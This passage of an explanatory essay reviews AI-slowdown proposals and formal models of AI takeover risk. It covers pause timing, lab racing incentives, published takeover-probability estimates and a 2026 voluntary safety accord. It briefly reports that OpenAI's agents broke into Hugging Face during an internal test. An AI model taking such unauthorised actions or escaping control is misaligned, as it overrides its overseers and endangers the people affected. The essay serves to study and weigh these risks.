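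The deal could still collapse after governments sign it. Plan A restrains algorithms more than chip production, so computing power would accumulate during the slowdown. A new race could then start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and go faster than the one the deal had prevented. Plan A calls this stock "dry tinder" and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the US would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war.

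Tom Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he imagines that the United States breaks the deal. China can then either race or have both countries' data centres destroyed, which would do enormous and immediate harm to its own citizens. Destruction wouldn't help China catch up, because the Americans could first copy their models and algorithms elsewhere. China would choose it only if it still believed that a fast takeoff was too dangerous for anybody, having just seen the US government abandon that belief. I think the threat's credibility is the weakest point of *AI 2040*.

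Kokotajlo concedes that the bargaining over who may destroy what could fail. An alternative that avoids the problem is to stop countries from building so many chips and let algorithms improve. If the deal then collapsed, there would be no stockpile of chips to use, and new data centres take years to build. A commenter who helped to produce the scenario's website thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances, and someone replying in the same discussion ranks it among about five plans competitive with Plan A.

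### Could cheaper algorithms escape the limits?

Both versions depend on dangerous AI needing large numbers of specialised chips. Another commenter on the announcement expects researchers to find a much more efficient learning algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He thinks Plan A would make matters worse by requiring companies to publish their research. He would instead restrict AI knowledge to people with security clearances, as governments did with radar and nuclear weapons.

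One reply was that a small laboratory is unlikely to make the discovery, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Another was that secrecy would create a new danger. If only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out, and the deal would depend on both being too frightened to try. One author added that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system is safe, though he was open to stricter rules if there were enough political will.

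These replies make an early breakthrough look less likely, but they don't help much if one occurs. Alexander accepts that a deal without trust becomes impossible once someone can train dangerous AI on a university department's computers, so he concludes that the two countries have to finish within a few decades. Unless its ban on algorithm research works, this is also a problem for Plan S, which needs the limits to hold for longer.

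### Liberty and progress

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers the complaint about surveillance. Governments already regulate the factories that make Xanax, and AI chips come from fewer factories with bigger owners. The chips are also very different from those in phones and laptops. He expects the rules to make the AI chip business one of the more annoying industries to work in but to have little effect on anyone else's freedom. This is convincing as long as dangerous AI requires these chips. He admits in his introduction to the plan that if it stops requiring them, holding the technology back could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

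Another worry is that Plan A lets two governments decide who may build what. Kokotajlo thinks the plan makes dictatorship less likely, because nobody can turn a six-month lead into a huge advantage and because public research makes it hard to give AI systems secret loyalties. But the plan doesn't rule it out. In one of the group's games, researchers solved alignment, and the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

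Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, during the supposed slowdown. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that such growth is realistic. If he is right, the plan would produce less wealth for the people and governments being asked to wait. Alexander argues that, under Plan A, AI capable of ending the world could also cure cancer by 2035, and that if AI turns out to be much less powerful, "none of this really matters". His defence leaves out the case in between, where AI could never have taken over but is useful enough that many people would die because of a delay.

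Séb Krier objects that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the opposite is true. Kokotajlo doesn't expect anyone to follow the plan as written. He told 80,000 Hours that if people succeed at all, they will do so by improvising, but that working through plans beforehand improves their chances.

### The estimates beside Greenblatt's

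Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, so agreement between his figures and the group's is not independent confirmation. The disagreements are more informative. He and Lifland use the same definition of Plan D, but their estimates differ by 30 percentage points, nearly as large as the effect the risk limit is supposed to have in the worked example.

Greenblatt's 7% is for his own 2025 Plan A, while Lifland's 28% is for the treaty in *AI 2040*. In the table, "takeover" means AI takeover. Hamamoto reports all the table's figures for *AI 2040* except Kokotajlo's.

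| Estimate | Condition | Event | Window | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025, Plan A | Strong international cooperation, about 10 years of lead time | Takeover | No dates | 7% |
| Greenblatt, 2025, Plan E | Almost no effort on safety | Takeover | No dates | 75% |
| Greenblatt, 2026, Plan C | Leading lab slows for at least a month, no domestic regulation | Takeover | No dates | about 20% |
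| Greenblatt, 2026, Plan D | Near full speed, at least 1% of resources on safety | Takeover | No dates | 45% |
| Lifland, *AI 2040*'s Plan A | Verified US–China slowdown with public research | Takeover | Attempt starts in early 2029, no end date | 28% |
| Lifland, Plan C+ | US regulation slows companies by at least two months | Takeover | Same | 55% |
| Lifland, Plan C | Same as Greenblatt's Plan C of 2026 | Takeover | Same | 60% |
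| Lifland, Plan D | Same as Greenblatt's Plan D of 2026 | Takeover | Same | 75% |
| Kokotajlo, *AI 2040*'s Plan A | Verified US–China slowdown with public research | "Total catastrophe" | No dates | about 15% |
| Worked example, full speed | Three US companies, no limit on risk | Irreversible takeover | 18-month takeoff | 75% |
| Worked example, risk limit | Three US companies, assessors and a government limit, US stays ahead of China | Irreversible takeover | Takeoff, counted as 18 months | about 40% |

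## How extra time changes the risk

The forecasters in the last two sections agree that more time makes an AI takeover less likely, but their estimates don't show how much one extra month would help, or when it would do harm. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that one can use to estimate both, if one accepts its assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) starts from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The paper is mainly about competition between labs, the subject of the next section, but its model of a single takeoff is useful on its own.

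Catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of human control over AI, which Gan attributes to misalignment. The model counts only catastrophes during the takeoff period and assumes that the danger then ends, for example because AI that surpasses the best experts and is still under control can help align its successors.

### A hazard with two sources

Gan measures capability with an index, $F$, that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. Safety knowledge, $S$, starts at zero and grows as researchers learn to align, inspect and test AI systems. The hazard $\lambda$, the rate per month at which catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred yet, is

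$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having a system of capability $F$ in use for a month. A deployed system can act against its developers, and each month gives it more opportunities. The term $k(F)$ is the danger of a step up in capability, when developers train a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Multiplying $k(F)$ by the speed of progress, $dF/dt$, gives a monthly rate. Gan calls the two dangers state hazard and step hazard, a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

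Safety knowledge, $S$, multiplies both dangers by $e^{-S}$, so adding 0.69 to $S$ halves them. This protection also applies to every later, stronger system.

Suppose a lab halves its speed and learns nothing about safety. It spends twice as long at each capability level, so the total state hazard doubles. The monthly step hazard halves but lasts twice as long, so its total stays the same. Slowing down therefore makes this lab less safe. Delay helps only if safety knowledge grows enough in the extra months to outweigh the longer exposure.

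To get the probability of catastrophe, $P$, Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff period, which lasts until month $T$:

$$H = \int_0^T \lambda\,dt, \qquad P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives $H = 0.12$ and a probability of about 11%. The probability is a little lower than the sum of the monthly hazards because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

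| Part of the model | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff at full speed | 18 months, 75% risk | AI Futures Project's example |
| Takeoff after a 12-month pause | 40% risk | AI Futures Project's figure for a limit on risk, which Gan applies to a pause |
| Computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
| Use of computing power | 50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers | Assumption |
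| Research speed with the same computing power | 10 times higher at the end than at the start | Assumption |
| Effect of more research computing | 4 times as much doubles the speed | Assumption |
| Sources of hazard at full speed | Half state, half step | Assumption |
| Hazard in the upper half of the capability range | 75% of the total | Assumption |
| Growth of safety knowledge | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |

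Capability takes about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to reach the end, because computing power keeps growing and better systems speed up research. Most of the danger falls in those three months. In a companion paper with the same model, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan puts the full-speed hazard at about 0.005 a month at the beginning and 1.2 a month at the very end. If the final rate lasted for a whole month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 70%.

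### Twelve months at the start

At full speed, the hazard adds up to $H = \ln 4 = 1.386$, which corresponds to a 75% risk. Now suppose the lab stops improving its systems for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, safety research keeps its usual share of computing power, and computing power doesn't grow. The lab then follows the same path it would have followed without the pause.

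At 0.086 a month, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to $S$. Every later hazard is then multiplied by $e^{-1.03}$, or 0.356, and what remains of the original total is

$$0.356 \times 1.386 \approx 0.493$$

The pause has a cost, because the lab's existing system stays in use and could still cause a catastrophe. Its state hazard is only 0.00235 a month at the start, and it falls as researchers learn more. Over the year this adds

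$$0.00235 \times \frac{1 - e^{-12 \times 0.086}}{0.086} \approx 0.018$$

The total is 0.511, and $1 - e^{-0.511}$ is 40%.

Gan chose both percentages, scaling the dangers to make the full-speed risk 75% and then setting the learning rate to make the risk after a pause 40%. Under these assumptions, safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard every month for a year's pause to have that effect. The calculation is not evidence that safety research works that fast.

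The AI Futures Project's 40% was not an estimate for a pause, and Gan says that applying it to one is a modelling assumption. If the same pause left a risk of 55%, Eli Lifland's estimate for a world with American safety rules, the equation would give a learning rate of about 0.048 a month, a little over half of Gan's.

The benefit of the year-long pause also depends on how risky a full-speed takeoff is. When Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25% and the same proportional cut in $H$, the pause lowers the risk to 10%. That is a reduction of 15 percentage points, compared with 35 in the main scenario.

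A lab could also take longer by working more slowly throughout. Halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months, because growing computing power makes up for much of the cut. To add 12 months, the lab would have to reduce the share from 50% to 7.7%, and the risk would then be 47%. This is higher than 40% partly because the lab spends longer with its later, more dangerous systems.

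### If researchers learn faster, slower or not at all

Gan varies the learning rate while keeping the underlying dangers, $h$ and $k$, the same. The risk at full speed changes too, because safety research continues during the takeoff whether or not there is a pause. The last column below is the difference between the risks with and without a pause.

| Learning rate, relative to 0.086 a month | Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause | Reduction (points) |
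|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 60.0% | 25.7 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0 |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 25.1% | 37.9 |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 15.3% | 35.8 |
| 2 | 31.6% | 5.8% | 25.8 |

The risk after the pause rises from 40% to 60% if researchers learn a quarter less, and falls to 5.8% if they learn twice as much. The pause removes the most risk at the learning rates in the middle of the table, because researchers who learn slowly gain less from the year, and when they learn very quickly there is less risk left to remove. Even at the highest learning rate, the pause still looks attractive because it cuts the risk by more than four fifths.

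With no learning, $e^{-S}$ stays at 1 and the pause gives no protection. If the full-speed risk were still 75%, twelve months at a hazard of 0.00235 a month would add 0.028 to $H$ and raise the risk to 75.7%. The increase is small only because the first system is barely dangerous. Near the end of the takeoff, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, so waiting one month at that rate would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe.

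If safety research achieves nothing, rules that slow research can do more harm than an early pause, because they make labs spend longer with their most capable systems. In that case, in Gan's companion paper, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the risk by 5.4 points. A rule that makes labs do AI research with models from 21 months earlier raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most towards the end.

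An exception is a pause at the start during which computing power keeps growing, which reduces the risk by 4.7 percentage points even when researchers learn nothing. The lab resumes with more chips, so it spends less time at each dangerous level. This faster progress removes 0.201 of hazard, while the pause itself adds 0.028. Pauses that begin after month 12.8 add more hazard than they remove.

This result depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. If going twice as fast more than doubles the monthly danger, a lab that catches up quickly after a pause could end up worse off. The AI Futures Project's "dry tinder" poses the same danger. Pausing in the hope of rushing afterwards would be unwise, and Gan doesn't recommend it.

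### Early or late?

The value of one more month of pause, measured in hazard saved, is

$$v = mA - w$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the month, $A$ is all the hazard still ahead, and $w$ is the state hazard of the system that stays in use. At the start, $v$ is $0.086 \times 1.386 - 0.002$, or about 0.117. It then falls, because the systems become more dangerous to keep running while less of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to protect. It turns negative at month 15.9 of 18.

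The effect of a pause also depends on how the lab uses its idle computing power. If the lab moves all the computing power used for capability research to safety research, it learns about safety 2.16 times as fast, and a month at the start is worth 0.255. A 12-month pause of this kind leaves a risk of 15%. If the lab instead uses all its computing power to serve customers, it learns at half the usual speed, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. Such pauses stop being worthwhile at month 14.8.

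All of this favours pausing early, but the roadmap by Greenblatt and Larsen has a responsible company pause late, once its AI systems can do much of the safety research. Gan tests their reasoning with a pause that moves research computing into safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, it is still best to pause at the beginning. If half of what researchers know becomes useless for the strongest systems, the best time is only slightly later, at month 2.1. If both are true, the best time is month 9.2, but waiting until then only reduces the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

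Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. For many settings of his model, the best policy is to move quickly to AGI (roughly human-level general AI) and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go much faster once researchers can study the real system. In his model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fairly rapid for about another year, and then close to its pre-AGI pace for several years. After that, the easy problems are gone and progress is very slow. Speeding up before AGI can even be worthwhile, because it starts the productive period sooner.

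The two models differ mainly in when AI is dangerous. Bostrom places the risk from AI at the moment of launch, so in his model developers can study a finished but undeployed system without risking a takeover. He also considers that the world might become more dangerous around that time, through new bioweapons or a major war, and finds that this shortens the best pause. In Gan's model, a very capable system is dangerous as long as it is in use, and most of the danger comes before the takeoff is complete. A late pause is therefore attractive only if developers can contain such a system while they work on it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which suggests that systems can be dangerous before launch.

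### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

A government that regulates AI would probably like to promise that the monthly risk will stay below some level and that its companies won't fall so far behind schedule that a foreign rival overtakes them. Gan's companion paper examines whether it can keep both promises. The scenario allows a delay of 12 months, because China could catch up in about a year. It limits the hazard to 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 each.

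Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the limit. Getting it under the limit therefore takes a certain amount of knowledge, however the lab arranges its work:

$$S \geq \ln 57 \approx 4.05$$

Because of diminishing returns, even a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research learns only 2.74 times as fast as usual. At the fitted learning rate, that is 0.236 a month, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, including 18 from a full-speed takeoff and 12 from the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the fitted scenario, 30 months aren't enough, and no rule can meet both guarantees.

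That bound is generous, since a lab that puts everything into safety never builds anything. Gan therefore constructs a policy that includes both safety and capability research. For the first year, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research. It then repeats the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research takes up an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the fitted scenario, and at 69% it leaves a risk of 8%. Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work between 57% and 69%.

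Customers would get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. It is hard to imagine companies agreeing to this, because many of them need customers' money to pay for their chips. If the government could be sure that research is at least as productive as in the fitted scenario, a milder version would be enough. The lab would spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then resume serving customers. The risk would again be 8%, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

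In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers who should give up computing power for safety research. Taking it from capability research slows the takeoff, but taking it from customers doesn't have to. Customers should give up all of it if they will receive a large enough share of computing power after the takeoff. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too.

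A government can't tell at present which case it is in, because nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. If that amount is half the fitted value, the government will have to break one of its promises by either accepting more danger or letting its companies fall more than a year behind. Gan suggests investing in measuring it, since better evidence would reduce what the government gives up to keep the promise and make the promise more credible. The 8% risk depends on the hazard staying far below the limit for most of the takeoff. If the hazard stayed at the limit for all 30 months, the risk would be 77%.

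### The cost of waiting

In Gan's scenario, a longer pause at the start always lowers the risk of AI catastrophe, and the rival is the only limit on the pause's length. Other models include some harm that continues while people wait.

Damon Binder's model of 2021, which Bostrom summarises, balances the danger of deploying superintelligence against the danger of living without it. Aligned superintelligence could protect people from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Let $a(t)$ be the probability that a system deployed at time $t$ is aligned, and $b$ the yearly rate at which some other disaster destroys humanity. The chance of reaching a good future is $e^{-bt}a(t)$, and it is highest when

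$$\frac{1}{a}\,\frac{da}{dt} = b$$

People should wait to deploy advanced AI as long as safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion each year than other dangers reduce it. If the risk of misalignment falls at a rate $g$ and other dangers reduce the chance of success at a rate $b$, they should deploy once the misalignment risk has dropped to $b/(b+g)$. With $b$ at 0.1% a year and $g$ at 10%, the threshold is about 1%.

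A government that fears destruction in a war might use a higher $b$ because it cares about its own survival. If it set $b$ at 1% a year, it would launch once the risk of misalignment fell to 9%. Better safety techniques can therefore increase the risk if they reach a developer that is impatient enough. Suppose researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk of misalignment from 15% to 8%. Humanity as a whole should still wait, but the government would launch, exposing the world to an 8% risk that it would otherwise have avoided for now.

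Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as well. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. In his simplest comparison, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is how long people would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone, it increases their life expectancy when

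$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%.

The 97% figure comes from a comparison between launching now and never launching that gives no weight to future generations, so it doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can be best for someone who does give future generations weight, if delay makes extinction less likely. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said a full judgment would have to include factors he had left out.

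In his more detailed models, which allow for waiting, launching at once is usually best if the initial risk is low. At higher risks some delay is worthwhile, typically a few years. Delays are longest when safety work makes moderately slow progress, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves too little if it is very slow. People who care less about the distant future should generally wait longer, since most of the promised benefit lies there. Giving priority to the old, sick and poor shortens the delay, because they have more to gain and less time to wait.

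Bostrom also lets the decision depend on safety tests. In this version, developers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another 20%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its remaining risk. Developers who follow the best policy launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones. The tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

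With Gan's numbers, Bostrom's argument supports a pause, though it is sometimes a reason to hurry. A year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths. If losing control of AI would kill everyone, reducing that risk from 75% to 40% would save about 2.8 billion lives in expectation, or about 45 times as many.

One can also estimate how long the pause should be by putting the deaths that Bostrom counts against waiting into Gan's equation. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. After $t$ months of pause at the start, one more month reduces $H$ by $0.117\,e^{-0.086t}$, which exceeds the monthly death rate until about month 47. On those assumptions, people should pause for nearly four years, by which time the risk from AI would be about 5%. With Binder's 0.1% a year in place of the death rate, they should pause for about seven years.

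Those durations are probably too long, because they depend on safety research staying equally productive throughout, and Bostrom expects it to slow down after the first year or so. But the first year of the pause passes both tests easily. In this scenario, the wait would have to last several years before ordinary deaths and other disasters made it a mistake, whereas China would need only about one year to catch up.

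## How competition between labs changes the risk

A lab whose leaders believed that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40% might still refuse to pause alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes both men to introduce a problem several groups have tried to model, in which companies that all fear a catastrophe may still go faster than any of them would like.

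### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes a race in which teams gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a skill level $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes an unspecified disaster with probability $1-s$.

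Cutting corners on safety gains little when $\mu$ is large, because skill mostly decides who wins, but a modest cut can win the race when $\mu$ is small.

Unlike a single careful developer, each team may also mind losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

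Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. (The authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be.) All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. The cost is an extra $\varepsilon$ of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, or $\varepsilon/n$ on average. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

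$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

with $s$ capped at 1. For $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win at its current safety level, so it has less to lose by gambling.

More information makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the paper's formulas to $\mu = 2$.

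| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will take large risks to make up for it. When everyone's skill is public, the best team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity $e$, so a close race is very dangerous. Teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, can't tell whether the race is close. Public information can still be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams can even reduce the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then rarely a weak team.

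Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't react to one another, which matters for the result about information. Extra time also has no value in the model, because nobody learns anything about safety by waiting.

### The prize and the shared danger

Gan puts three competing labs into the takeoff model from the last section, where safety knowledge grows with time. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps its ordinary value as a company, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the ordinary value of all three combined.

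Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee a win, because customers can switch to a later model. A one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating each rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins with probability 55%, compared with one third if all three are level.

The labs go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. First, a lab that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize, although the industry as a whole gains nothing because somebody wins at any speed. Second, a lab that speeds up endangers all three companies but counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Gan calls this second effect the hazard externality.

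One can measure both by asking how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard, $H$, before a lab would accept it. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for every lab to maximise their joint profits, the only cost of a month is that profits arrive later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the month is worth taking if it removes at least 0.25% of hazard (0.0025 in $H$). A lab on its own also loses 2.5% through worse odds of the prize, so the month costs it 2.75%. It counts only a third of the hazard that the month removes, so the reduction has to be three times as large, or about 8.3%. In general, with $N$ labs, discount rate $r$, a prize that makes up a share $\pi$ of the industry's value, and $\kappa$ for how much a head start helps, the threshold is

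$$Nr + \kappa (N-1)\pi = 0.75\% + 7.5\% \approx 8.3\%$$

A racing lab will therefore refuse to delay by a month to cut the hazard by 5%, even though all three labs would be better off if they delayed together.

The faster the labs go, the more hazard an extra month removes, so they slow down until another month would remove less than their threshold. The table below shows where they end up, with the duration in the second row calculated from Gan's formula.

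| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 11.8% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

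The top row is an input, since Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing labs would spend exactly half of their computing power on research, as in the last section's full-speed takeoff. The other rows follow from the model. A common rule can reduce research to almost nothing and the takeoff will still finish, because computing power doubles every six months. But the rule would delay the end of the takeoff by more than four years, far longer than the year China might need to catch up, so 47% is closer to what a rule in one country could achieve.

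### How much of the gap each force explains

The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under an unrestricted common rule. Removing the prize contest while labs still ignore the danger to others cuts the risk from 75% to 11.8%, a drop of 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If labs first start to count all the danger from their own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then cuts it by another 27 points, or 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

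The order of removal matters because each force strengthens the other. A lab that counts a third of the danger demands three times as much safety in return for anything it gives up, including its chance of the prize. Removing either force therefore also removes the extra effect they had together, so that effect is attributed to whichever force is removed first. The 91% correctly measures the effect of removing only the contest, but it does not follow that the hazard externality explains the other 9%.

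The result also depends on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is. Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25%, Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate of the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. A common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%, so the gap is only 21 percentage points. Removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, but the average over both orders is 44%, so the hazard externality is the larger cause on average. When each month is less dangerous, labs need less encouragement to spend half of their computing power on research, so a weaker contest produces the same speed in the model.

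This affects what a government should try to change. At 75%, making the contest half as decisive would by itself slow the labs to 8% research and reduce the risk to 49%, nearly as much as a common rule with a one-year delay. Rules that made it easy for customers to switch between AI companies might have some of that effect. At 25%, it would be relatively more useful to make labs pay for the danger they impose on others, for example through risk-based fees. Ordinary lawsuits wouldn't work, because nobody could collect damages after a takeover.

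### More labs, open research and one lab's restraint

In Gan's model, two racing labs use 11% of their computing power for capability research, finish in almost 28 months and run a 53% risk. Four or five labs use 95%, the maximum, which leaves 5% for safety. They finish in under 15 months with a risk of 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the whole increase comes from stronger incentives to hurry. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

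Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more risk, though their firms share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety, and splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but where there are few competitors it may also make AGI safer, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work. This complicates the case for governments limiting access to chips. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress. The authors also suggest that a cautious public project could encourage private firms to behave more carefully.

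Open research could slow labs to the pace of a common rule without setting any limit, as it does in Gan's model. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so labs gain nothing by trying to beat each other. Each lab's research also brings advanced AI sooner for every lab and raises the shared danger in the same proportion, so each lab weighs the whole danger against the whole gain in time.

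This gives some theoretical support to *AI 2040*'s publication requirement, but publication would work less well in practice. Any delay before a lab published would give it a head start, and labs would be tempted to keep their best ideas private. Foreign rivals could also use what was published. Telling the public how much computing power goes to safety is a different policy and wouldn't remove the contest between labs.

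A single lab's restraint has much less effect. If one of the three adopts the common-rule pace on its own, the others slow only from 50% to 35% research. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three were bound to that pace. Most of this fall comes from the lab's own slowdown. Even if its rivals hadn't slowed at all, the risk would have fallen to about 61%, because one of three sources of danger would have almost disappeared. More moderate restraint is no more efficient. A lab that goes down to 10% research on its own reduces the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

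In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, three labs would respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize were worth more than three times a company's ordinary value, and by speeding up if it were worth less. At his baseline ratio of exactly three, they wouldn't respond. Nobody knows the true ratio, so a lab that slows down in the hope of leading others can't be sure they will follow.

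### Safety rules that leave speed free

Governments may find it easier to require safety work than to limit speed. Gan tests such a requirement by making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times the usual share. The labs then put the rest into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

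Safety research makes the labs' systems less dangerous, so another month of delay protects them less and they hurry. Better safety techniques also lead them to speed up. If researchers learn about safety twice as fast, the risk falls only to 44%, compared with 31.6% if the labs didn't speed up. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels only a quarter to a third of the benefit, so safety rules are worth having even without a speed limit.

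The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a recent attempt at rules of this kind. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, let in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. It mentions that turning the steps into law later may make sense.

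Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. Even a law that made all four steps compulsory would leave the choice of speed to the labs. This follows almost directly from the model's assumption that speed depends only on the research share that labs choose. An auditor's warning might persuade a real board to delay a dangerous system, which the model can't represent. But the accord doesn't require the board to act or the company to publish the auditor's findings. The AI Futures Project's limit on risk would go further, because a lab that exceeded it would have to change its plans.

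A rule that labs agreed among themselves would also raise antitrust questions. The companies that signed the accord will meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks these meetings may already raise antitrust concerns. Gan argues for treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless.

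### Would labs race without a prize?

The model's weakest point is that Gan assumes the racing speed and then works out how strong the contest must be to produce it. This attributes all of a lab's hurry to the contest, though some of it might come from its founders' ambition or their belief that a rival would be less careful. Labs in the model also can't choose how much computing power to use for safety, and they earn nothing from customers before the end of the takeoff. If they could choose, they would move computing power from customers to safety, whereas real labs need the revenue from customers.

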